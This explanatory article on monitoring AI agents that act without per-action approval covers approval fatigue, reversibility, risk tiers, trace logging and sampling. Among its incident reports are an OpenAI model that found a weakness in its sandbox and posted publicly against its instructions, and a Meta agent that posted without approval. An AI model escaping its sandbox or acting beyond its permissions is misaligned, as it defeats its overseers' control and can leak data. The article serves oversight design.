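# Monitoring AI agents that act without approval for each action: records, warning signals and sampling

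## Agents that act without asking first

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, for example to edit files, change customer records or send messages. Many such products can pause before each step so that a person can accept or refuse it, but organisations often switch that pause off. Instead, they monitor the agent by recording what it does, running automatic checks on its actions and asking people to review some of them afterwards. How far monitoring can replace a person's consent depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it in time.

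### Agents, actions and runs

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, gives a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools for acting outside itself, such as running code or messaging another agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that an agent, unlike a chatbot or a fixed script, works in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts the plan and continues until the task is done or it needs a person. For example, an agent that files receipts from a business trip reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy, a step that nobody listed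 when assigning the task.

An agent interacts with the outside world only through tool calls. The model produces a structured request, such as an instruction to update a customer's address, and the software around the model carries it out and returns the result. An *action* is one tool call that reads or changes something outside the agent. A *run* is the whole sequence of actions an agent takes on one task.

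In an invented example, a company's customer-support agents handle 4,000 requests a day. Each request is one run, and each run consists of five actions, all of them changes to records. The agent might correct an address, move the customer to another tariff, apply a credit, set a delivery date and close the ticket. The agents therefore make 20,000 record changes a day. Real agents also look things up, which the example ignores.

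### Ways of permitting an action

Under *per-action approval*, a person must accept each action before the software carries it out. In its Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also return an action to the operator, who can change its details or add context before it goes ahead, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

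Lists can set in advance which actions an agent may take without asking. In Claude's apps, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, allowed with approval or blocked, so the agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of evaluation: rules that forbid an action come first and override everything else, rules that allow an action come next, and a person decides whatever remains. Lists need few resources and are predictable, but they usually apply to kinds of action, so a rule that allows address changes also allows a change to the wrong customer's address.

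In an automatic check, a program, often a second language model, examines a specific action before it runs and either allows or blocks it. Claude Code's auto mode is one example. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar mode, reports that its checking model blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in that mode. When an action is blocked, the agent usually receives an explanation and can often find a safer way to do the same thing.

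*Review after the fact* means that a person or program examines an action after the software has carried it out. Claude Code has a mode for this as well, in which the agent edits files in the user's working folder without asking and the user reads the changes later.

Real products combine these methods. In auto mode, a fixed list allows read-only tools, and edits inside the user's project skip the check because version control stores every earlier state of the files, so the edits can be reviewed later. Most other actions go through the automatic check. Some products also change when the user gives approval. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user approves a plan for the whole task before the agent starts editing, instead of approving its actions one by one.

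### What monitoring adds to testing and sandboxing

Developers test agents in controlled settings before release to find out what they can do and how they fail. Monitoring shows what agents do with real customers and real data. Tests can't show this in advance, partly because it depends on how much freedom people give the agent, which tasks they assign it and how closely they watch it.

Sandboxing means confining an agent so that its actions can reach only certain files, programs or networks. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes it from permission. The permission mode determines whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs. In the support company, a sandbox can keep the agents out of the payroll system, but it can't detect when an agent changes the wrong customer's address. Any agent that does useful work needs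 access to something that matters, and it can still make mistakes with what it can access.

An agent that is allowed to delete jobs on a computing cluster can still make the mistake of guessing which job the user meant. Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents includes mistakes of this kind. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

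### Why approval of each action gives way

The first problem is labour. If a reviewer at the support company spends ten seconds on each action, 20,000 actions take about 56 hours a day, which is full-time work for seven people. At a minute each, the company needs 42 people. Each customer also has to wait for a reviewer to make five decisions.

A company might accept that drawback if people reviewed each request carefully. The engineering post reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts they see, and it describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after seeing many prompts. The 93% figure alone doesn't establish this, because attentive users would also accept 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To tell whether users are paying attention, a company would need to know how they read the prompts and which bad actions they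 approve.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the respondents are probably less careful than the figures suggest. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

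In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions overreached by going beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who approved or refused every action blocked only 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Some of their approvals may reflect preference more than inattention, since nearly everyone was happy for the agent to call the airport to confirm the flight, which also counted as overreach. Excluding that call, these participants still approved about a third of the overreaching actions. The session lasted around eleven minutes, too short to show the effect of habits that build up over months.

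In one of Yan's other two groups, a model reviewed the actions and referred only some of them to the person. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved 46% of them anyway. In the other group, participants wrote their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time, and this group blocked the least overreach of the three. The weak point in all three designs was the person's approval of prompts.

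Some approval prompts give the user little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script means approving whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that judging an action may require information from outside it. A support agent's request to apply a £20 credit looks fine to someone who doesn't know that the agent applied the same credit two steps earlier.

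Sending a reviewer more prompts may even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and calculates that the second can be less safe because the reviewer tires and starts approving by reflex. The result comes from a model of fatigue rather than a study of human reviewers, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is. In responses to a US government consultation, which the Singapore Consensus summarises, Anthropic and Perplexity also named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

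### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, provides the best evidence so far on how people change their supervision with practice. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between the user's messages), and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as people no longer approving each step and instead watching for trouble. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user, and in its terms these people move from approver towards observer.

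This reading is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may only reflect people eventually changing that setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within months of signing up was also a heavy user, and may have had different habits from the start. The finding carries over only partly to the support company. A programmer who interrupts an agent is watching it work, but nobody watches 4,000 support runs a day, so the company has to build a way to get the information a programmer gets by glancing at the screen.

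Besides programmers' sessions, the same study examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own software had made through Anthropic's public interface. Claude classified the calls, which date from late 2025 and early 2026. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. When Anthropic's staff checked the labels, they found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is best treated as an upper limit. The 0.8% figure depends on the definition of "irreversible", which people dispute. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. If the same share of the support company's actions were irreversible, there would still be 160 irreversible changes every day.

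Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. In August 2026 it made the automatic check the default on most plans. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), claimed that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's own testing. Five months earlier, the engineering post had called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves each action carefully. These statements can both be true if few people review actions that carefully. Staff told Simon Willison that inside the company "almost every single person uses auto mode", according to his blog post, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

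### The argument for doing without approval

That people approve badly is a reason to distrust approval. It doesn't show that an organisation can safely drop it. For that, a further argument is necessary, and it has four premises:

1. Someone can undo a wrong action at a bounded cost.
2. The record is good enough for a reviewer to recognise that the action was wrong.
3. Automatic checks and samples find the wrong action while someone can still undo it.
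4. Someone then stops the agent and repairs the damage.

If all four hold, approval of each action is unnecessary, because a mistake costs no more than its discovery and repair.

Suppose a support agent changes the address of the wrong Maria Jensen. The mistake is easy to undo until a parcel leaves for the new address. A reviewer can see the error only if the record shows which Maria Jensen wrote in, and the company can restore the old address only if it kept it. A check or a reviewer has to get to the case before the next dispatch. Then someone with the authority to do so has to pause the agents, restore the address and look for other customers with the same problem. If any of these is missing, a parcel can still go to a stranger.

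A reviewer who reads one run in twenty leaves nineteen unread, so the third premise can't mean that the company finds every mistake. For the argument to work, either automatic checks must cover the actions that no person reads, or mistakes must recur often enough for a sample to expose their common cause. Any mistakes that are still missed must also do little enough harm for the company to tolerate.

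## Which actions are reversible and how risky they are

An action is *reversible* if someone can undo both the technical change and its effects, at a bounded cost and within a known time. To judge this, a company has to ask whether the system can restore its earlier state, whether anyone can undo the effects on people and other systems, how long that remains possible and what it costs.

Staff can sometimes correct a record after it is too late to undo the effects of the error. The *undo window* is the time after an action during which someone can still undo its effects. If an agent changes the address on the wrong Maria Jensen's account, the window closes when a parcel leaves for that address, though staff can edit the record for as long as the account exists.

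### Restoring a state and compensating for an effect

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, whoever does the repair already has the right to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, when an agent changes a delivery address, a log of old addresses meets only the first condition. If the delivery firm holds its own copy of the address, the company also needs a way to correct that copy.

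When nobody can restore the earlier state, the company may still be able to *compensate* with a further action that makes up for the effect, such as sending a second parcel, correcting a wrong message or refunding a charge. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensation in agent software to sagas, a database design from 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that cancels it. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the cancelling steps for the third, second and first.

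Waghmare and Sufi accept compensation only if its cost is known and bounded and the party using the agent considers the result equivalent. This test leaves out the customer, who may not think a £10 voucher makes up for a birthday present that went to a stranger. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it costs too much. This is a sensible rule for monitoring, because a repair that the company will never pay for doesn't protect anyone.

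Restoring an earlier state can also destroy good work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed the same file. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the other writer's work in all eight trials. A procedure that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The researchers built these files for the experiment, so the results show how restoration can go wrong but not how often it does. The support company should restore an old address only if the record still contains the address that the agent wrote. If the customer has corrected it since, an automatic restoration would bring back an outdated address.

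### Undo in agent software

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to let agents act first and rely on being able to undo their actions. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to judge the action beforehand. They called checking the result *post-facto validation* and compared it to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but conceded that checking the process might be better for an audit report.

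Acting first is risky, so GoEX, the software they built, combined undo with *damage confinement*, which means limiting in advance how much harm an agent can do where undo isn't possible. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to their bank account. GoEX confined damage crudely, by looking for the name of a service in the user's request and giving the agent the credentials for that service only.

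GoEX offered two ways to undo a change. With *reversal*, a language model writes an operation that undoes the change, and the software tests it on a small mock-up before anyone relies on it. With *versioning*, the software keeps the earlier state, using the version-control program Git for files and, for databases, holding a change open until the user confirms or cancels it. Reversal lets other people keep using the database, but it depends on the model writing the right operation. Versioning guarantees the result but is slower. Holding a change open until a person confirms it is also very close to asking for approval, so at 20,000 changes a day the support company would again have a queue of changes waiting for approval. The paper describes a design and doesn't test whether people who use it catch more mistakes.

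Rubrik, a data-security company, announced an undo tool for AI agents called Agent Rewind in August 2025. According to the company's description in Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025), the tool records every action, links it to the prompt that led to it, and restores the affected data and settings to a safe earlier point. This would correct an address in a database but would not bring back a parcel already sent there.

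Tools for programmers have similar limits. Anthropic's Claude Code can rewind edits made with its file-editing tools, but it doesn't track files changed by shell commands. The equivalent feature in the company's software kit for developers also misses edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), according to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*. The same change can therefore be easy or hard to undo, depending on how the agent made it. Kiro, a coding tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, keeps its checkpoints only for the current session. A reviewer who opens the work the next morning may have no earlier version to restore, unless the programmer also uses ordinary version control.

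*POLAR* describes two research systems that go further in some respects. SagaLLM plans compensating actions when it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions, and a separate undo agent can reverse them, starting with the latest. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that shows which steps the software can undo and marks the effects it can't, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

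Still, most researchers have paid little attention to undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that they covered rollback less than any other part of the memory life cycle. The word "undo" can also mislead, because it may refer only to the agent's own context. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes this context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world. If a company resets a support agent to the moment before it sent a message, the agent loses all trace of the message, but the customer still has it.

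### Actions that lacked permission

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, presents AgentRelBench, a test of the damage that agents do in business databases, and distinguishes two kinds of irreversible damage. Damage is *substrate-irreversible* if the agent's tools can't undo it, as when an agent deletes certain records or sends a notification. *Governance-irreversible* damage comes from an act that needed an authorisation nobody can supply afterwards, so it can remain even after the company restores everything the agent changed.

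In Khurdi's main example of the governance kind, an agent moves a change to a company's computer systems forward without the required approval from a board. Anyone can set the status field back, and the tool that edits it counts as reversible, but resetting the field doesn't supply the missing approval. The support company would face the same problem if an agent moved a customer to another tariff without the consent its rules require. The company could move the customer back and refund the difference, but the customer would still have had a contract they never agreed to for some days.

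An action that needs a particular person's authorisation shouldn't rely on review after the fact, even if the company could easily reset the data. A board reviews a change beforehand so that it can refuse it, while a reviewer who reads the record a day later can only report that the agent skipped the step. Calling a skipped approval "irreversible" arguably stretches the word, since nobody can change the past and every mistake would qualify. There may also be no practical harm if the board would have approved the change anyway. The distinction is still useful because it shows when a review comes too late.

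### Hard cases

An edit to a file under version control is reversible as long as the company keeps the history. It stops being reversible if saving the file triggers something else. For example, an edit to a price list that a web shop loads every five minutes can lead to orders at the wrong price before anyone checks the history.

A deletion with a 30-day recovery period has a clear undo window, but the window starts with the deletion and not with its discovery. The company can repair the mistake only if

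review lag + repair time < undo window,

where *review lag* is the time between an action and the review of it. If staff review deletions weekly, they still have at least 23 days to restore a record. If they review monthly, a record that an agent deleted just after one review may be gone by the next. People also tend to miss seldom-used records last, so complaints from colleagues are a poor substitute for review. And the customer may suffer in the meantime, for example if the agent deleted a note about a medical device that must not lose power.

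A company that sends a small refund to the wrong customer could ask for the money back. If the refund is only £20, the staff time and lost goodwill may outweigh the money recovered, so the company may prefer to write it off. The refund is then permanent, but the loss is small and falls on the company. The danger is that many wrong refunds add up. If each of the 4,000 daily runs includes a £20 refund and 1% of the refunds are wrong, the company loses £800 a day, or £292,000 a year. A fixed daily limit on refunds limits the loss, and Waghmare and Sufi likewise suggest a pre-approved budget for actions that a company can compensate for.

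Researchers disagree about whether messages to customers are reversible. *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can make up for. Waghmare and Sufi class any message that an agent deliberately sends to an outsider as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored copy. The classification should depend on the message's content. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date if it arrives before the customer takes a day off work to wait for the parcel. If the message contained another customer's bank details, a correction doesn't help, because the recipient has already read them.

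The number of actions that count as irreversible depends heavily on the definition. Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue covers 536 tools that agents can use, and it labels 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. Anthropic counted the calls agents made rather than the tools available to them, and put the irreversible share at 0.8%. The catalogue's labels are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, 75 of his ratings matched the catalogue and 67 were stricter.

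A change to data access settings can expose data before anyone reverses it, even if the change looks easy to reverse. In an incident at Meta in March 2026, which The Information first reported, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could access sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It said that nobody had misused user data and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

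Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the agent exposed the data. In the more detailed accounts, the agent only wrote a forum post, which anyone with the right access could have deleted, and a person made the change that exposed the data. Someone who judged the post by its technical change alone would have called it harmless. Meta could close the access again, but an employee who had read the data would still know what it said. Such an access change can be fully undone only until the first unauthorised person opens the data, and the company can't know in advance when that will be.

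A case at OpenAI shows how little time there can be to undo an action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's rules asked for a pull request, a proposed change on a public website that anyone can read. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened a pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from a model made by Anthropic. Only a useful training method got out, but if the request had contained a password or a customer list, closing it would not have undone the leak.

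The last case involves 10,000 small errors that are each easy to reverse. Suppose a fault leads the support agents to enter a wrong value in 5% of their 20,000 daily changes, and nobody notices for ten days. If an employee needs three minutes to check and correct each record, the repair takes 500 hours. Four people who each spend seven hours a day on it need about 18 working days. If the next bills go out in ten working days, they will have corrected 5,600 records by then, and 4,400 customers will get a wrong bill. A batch of errors is reversible in practice only if

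number of errors × time per repair ≤ working hours available before the undo window closes.

A script could restore all the records in minutes, but only if the company saved the old values and can tell the wrong changes from the right ones. If a person has to read each case to tell them apart, the script saves little time.

### Risk tiers

How closely a company should watch an action depends on its likely harm as well as its reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. A company therefore needs *risk tiers*, which are groups of actions with similar likely harm that it monitors in the same way. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend tiers for whole deployments, with less monitoring for an agent that summarises meeting notes than for one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. Support agents take both trivial and serious actions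 in a single run, so the support company has to assign tiers to kinds of action instead.

An action's risk tier depends on severity (how badly one mistake can hurt the person or company affected), breadth (how many people or records the mistake reaches before someone is likely to stop it), likelihood (how often the agent gets this kind of action wrong) and the undo window (how long the action can still be reversed).

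- **Low risk:** a mistake costs little, affects few records and stays reversible for much longer than the company needs to find and repair it.
- **Medium risk:** a mistake does noticeable but bounded harm, or a little harm to many people, and the company can expect to repair it or compensate for it in time.
- **High risk:** a mistake can do serious harm, or harm that nobody can make good, or its undo window may close before the company can find and repair it.

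The company has to set its own figures for these words, such as up to £20 for "little" and fewer than 100 records for "few".

A severity scale that ignores the number of changes can rate a widespread error as minor. AgentRelBench rates each tool and then gives a run the rating of its most severe change, so a run that wrongly reassigned 189 support cases still counted as low severity. Khurdi kept the scale because there was no defensible way to weigh the number of changes against their kind. A company still has to decide how many trivial errors amount to a serious one.

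An action in the high-risk tier should stay there even if an error is unlikely, though a high likelihood of error can move an action up from a lower tier. At 20,000 actions a day, an error that occurs once in a million actions happens about every 50 days. The company also won't have enough data on a new agent to know that its error rate is that low.

| Action | What a repair can achieve | Undo window | Tier |
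|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control that triggers nothing else | Restores the file | As long as the history exists | Low |
| Refund of £20 within a daily limit | Recovers the money, or the company accepts the loss | Not needed, because the limit caps the loss | Low |
| Deletion with a recovery period | Restores the record, but not the service missed meanwhile | 30 days from the deletion | Medium |
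| Email with a wrong delivery date | Corrects the information | Until the customer acts on it | Medium |
| Email with another customer's private data | Nothing that recalls the data | None | High |
| Opening access to sensitive data | Closes the access | Until someone opens the data | High |
| Post on a public website | Removes the post | Until someone reads or copies it | High |
| Small record change that one fault could repeat 10,000 times | Restores the records that staff or a script reach in time | Until the next bill | Medium, or high if repairs can't finish in time |

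These placements depend on the circumstances. The deletion belongs in the high tier if the company reviews deletions only once a month or if a missing record could endanger someone. The refund moves to a higher tier if the company removes the daily limit.

### Actions that need a decision beforehand

Review after the fact suits the low and medium tiers. It doesn't suit actions that reveal private or confidential information, publish something, widen access to sensitive data, delete something permanently or make a large payment that the company can't recall. It also doesn't suit actions that need a particular person's authorisation or consent, or actions whose undo window closes before anyone could find and repair a mistake. Reviewing these actions later can't help the people already harmed, though it can help the company prevent further mistakes.

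The company can ask a person to approve each such action, have an automatic check block those that look wrong, or withhold the tool from the agent. Approval is more practical here because there are fewer prompts. If the support company's agents take 160 irreversible actions a day, a reviewer who spends a minute on each needs less than three hours. Reviewers may still approve some carelessly, but they have time to read them.

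The company can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. It can hold outgoing emails for an hour, keep deleted data recoverable for a set period, or delay a tariff change until the next day. Each of these gives it time to cancel or undo the action, though holding an email helps only if a check or a reviewer gets to it within the hour.

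## What has to be recorded

A reviewer who opens a run the next morning can rely only on the record. It has to be detailed enough for the reviewer to find a wrong action and work out how to repair it. Standard monitoring software often records too little for either purpose.

### Logs, metrics and traces

A *log* is a list of dated entries that each describe one event, such as an address change on account 9025 at 09:14. A *metric* is a number that software measures repeatedly, such as refunds per hour. A *span* is the record of one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, and a *trace* is the linked set of spans for one run. In ordinary web services, each span has an identifier, a start time, a duration and the identifier of the step that started it, so software can rebuild the sequence (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Trace Sampling 2.0*).

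If refunds double at 2 p.m., a metric shows the jump but not which refunds caused it. A log lists the refunds but may not connect them to the messages that led to them. A trace links each refund to the customer's message and the model's output in between. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) consider traces the most important of these records for overseeing agents because they connect the separate logs and metrics.

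Engineers often use *monitoring* narrowly, to mean watching chosen measures to see whether a system works. *Observability* means being able to work out from records what a system did and why, even when nobody foresaw the question. An *audit trail* is a record that an outsider can use as evidence, so it has to cover every relevant action, identify who was responsible and reveal any later changes to the record. For example, a support company's dashboard could show 99.9% of tool calls succeeding while its agents change the wrong customers' addresses. Full traces would let the company investigate those errors, but if any engineer could edit them, the company couldn't use them to prove to a regulator what had happened.

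### One run, span by span

Suppose Maria Jensen, who holds account 4471, writes that she has moved to 14 Mill Lane. She asks for delivery on Friday, a cheaper tariff and a £20 credit for a late parcel. The support software identifies her by her email address, but it also shows the agent another account, 9025, under the same name, and the agent picks that one. If the model chooses one action at a time, the trace has 11 spans: one for the whole run, five for model calls and five for tool calls.

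| Span | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Whole run, 09:14:02 to 09:14:31 | The customer's message; the customer the agent acted for (account 4471); the agent's name and version; how the run ended |
| Model call 1 | The versions of the model and the prompt; the text the model received; its request to change an address |
| Tool call 1: change address | Arguments: account 9025, 14 Mill Lane. Permission: agents may change an address at the customer's written request. Result: success. Before: 3 Elm Road. After: 14 Mill Lane |
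| Tool call 2: change tariff | Arguments: account 9025, Basic. Permission: the customer's written consent. Result: success. Before: Standard. After: Basic |
| Tool call 3: apply credit | Arguments: account 9025, £20. Permission: credits up to £20. Result: success. Balance before: £0. After: £20 |
| Tool call 4: set delivery date | Arguments: account 9025, Friday. Permission: any free delivery day. Result: success. Before: Wednesday. After: Friday |
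| Tool call 5: close ticket | Arguments: the ticket's number. Permission: agents may close tickets they have handled. Result: success. Before: open. After: closed |
| Model calls 2 to 5, one before each later tool call | The same fields as model call 1, with the latest tool result added to the text |

All five tool calls returned success. A reviewer can see the mistake only by comparing the customer in the first row with the account in the arguments. The values before and after each change should come from the customer database, because an agent can misreport what it did.

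After an error, the company needs each field for a different question:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | What did the customer ask for? |
| Tool and arguments | Which record did the agent try to change, and how? |
| Result | Did the system accept the change? |
| Value before | What should staff restore? |
| Value after | Has anyone edited the record since? |
| Agent's name and version | Which agents should the company pause? |
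| Customer the agent acted for | Did it change the right person's record? |
| Permission relied on | Did the agent break a rule, or is the rule too loose? |
| Versions of model and prompt | Did the errors begin with an update? |
| Times and links | Did the agent repeat a step, and has the parcel left? |

It's harder to find out why the model picked account 9025. One clue is that the text it received contained two accounts with the same name. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan summarises a 2024 proposal he wrote with colleagues, which recommends *activity logs* of an agent's inputs and outputs. He suggests that logs of an agent's memory and reasoning could help explain a malfunction, and that logs of its tool use could reveal its effects on other people. For the support company, the logs of tool use matter more, because staff can restore an address without knowing why the agent changed it.

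### Attempts that failed or stopped

A record of completed changes leaves out what the agent tried and failed to do. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, explains why this matters for estimating risk. He calculates the chance that an agent's next attempt has an effect outside its permitted scope as

e = a × b,

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. Suppose one agent goes out of scope in 10% of its attempts and the sandbox stops 99 in every 100 of those. Another goes out of scope in only 0.1% of its attempts, but nothing stops it. Both cause an out-of-scope effect in 0.1% of attempts. The sandboxed agent needs better instructions or training, while the other needs tighter permissions. A company can tell these cases apart only if it also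 records blocked attempts.

The record should also include how each run ended. An agent that gives up and asks a person for help has behaved well, unlike one that keeps retrying until it reaches a limit. Bouke found that 79 of 102 agent-safety evaluations published from January 2025 to September 2026 counted reaching the limit as an ordinary failure. None reported everything needed to estimate all of his model's rates. These were published tests, so companies' internal logs may be better. The support company can separate runs that reach the limit from other failures by labelling every run with one of a few fixed endings, such as completed, handed to a person, out of scope or stopped at the retry limit.

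### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A company that uses agents from several makers needs all the agents to record the same things under the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, publishes standard names, which it calls *semantic conventions*. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the conversation, the model requested, the model that generated the response, and the agent's name, identifier and version. The two models can differ, for example when software requests "gpt-4" and a particular dated version generates the response.

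OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual steps, including tool calls. As of April 2026, the tool-call span had fields for the tool's name, type and description, a call identifier and any error. It also had fields for the arguments and result, but software fills these in only if the user turns them on. The span had no dedicated fields for the person the agent acted for, the permission it relied on or the values before and after the change. The support company would have to add those itself.

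The conventions also recommend that software not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. With these defaults, the trace of Maria Jensen's run would list five successful tool calls with their names and durations, but no account numbers or addresses, so a reviewer couldn't distinguish it from a correct run. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore have thousands of traces and still be unable to recognise this kind of mistake.

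OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the content. A developer can put it directly on the spans, which suits testing before release or storage that already meets privacy rules. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span, so that the company can restrict access to it separately. As of April 2026, the project had not documented a common way to write these references.

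The agent conventions still have the status "Development", so they can change. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.41 changed the rules for naming tool-call spans. OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep using the older names until the user opts into the new ones. Two products in the same company can therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for one name will miss the other product's runs. The support company should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

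Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 moved the generative-AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) found in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Fitting the conventions to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

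### Keeping every trace or only some

Many companies store only a sample of their traces. Choosing which traces to store is a separate decision from choosing which actions people will read. Staff can go back to an unread action only if the company stored it.

In *head-based sampling*, the software decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace, for example by picking 5% of requests at random. In *tail-based sampling*, it waits until the trace is complete and then keeps those that look useful, such as traces with errors or long delays. Both methods normally discard the rest.

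Suppose the support company keeps a random 5% of its traces, or 200 of its 4,000 daily runs, and the agents confuse two customers in 40 runs a day. On average the company keeps two of those 40 traces, and on any given day there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that it keeps none. If a reviewer finds one such error after ten days and searches the traces for every run in which the agent changed a different account from the customer's, the search will find only about 20 of the roughly 400 affected customers. The customer database may list every address change, but without the traces nobody can tell which customer asked for each one.

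Tail-based sampling helps only if the wrong runs look unusual. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service request that finished at normal speed with a success status, although an entry inside one span recorded a serious configuration failure. A sampler that judged the trace by its speed and status would discard it. The confused Maria Jensen run is even harder to detect, because every tool call succeeded and no entry records an error.

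Routine traces can also be useful because engineers often diagnose a fault by comparing a bad run with a good one. Wu and colleagues report that three tail-based methods kept over 80% of abnormal traces but under 1% of normal ones. They cite an earlier study of industrial systems in which up to 27.17% of searches for a trace failed because the system had discarded it.

Some evidence supports discarding traces. Yang and colleagues introduced faults into a test system and collected over 1.4 million traces. Programs that looked for the cause of a fault were more accurate with the sample selected by Yang and colleagues' method than with the full set, presumably because the sample contained fewer routine traces. But finding the cause of a fault is a different task from finding everyone affected. A few good examples may be enough to explain why agents confuse customers with the same name, but the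 company still needs a record of every run to correct all the addresses.

Wu and colleagues propose keeping every trace but dropping the spans that software can infer from others. On two test systems, this reduced data volume by 81.2% and kept 98.1% of the faulty spans. Their method uses program code to determine which steps must occur together, so it probably wouldn't transfer directly to agents, which choose their next step as they go. A company can still keep a short record of every action and delete the bulky model text sooner.

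### Cost, privacy and retention

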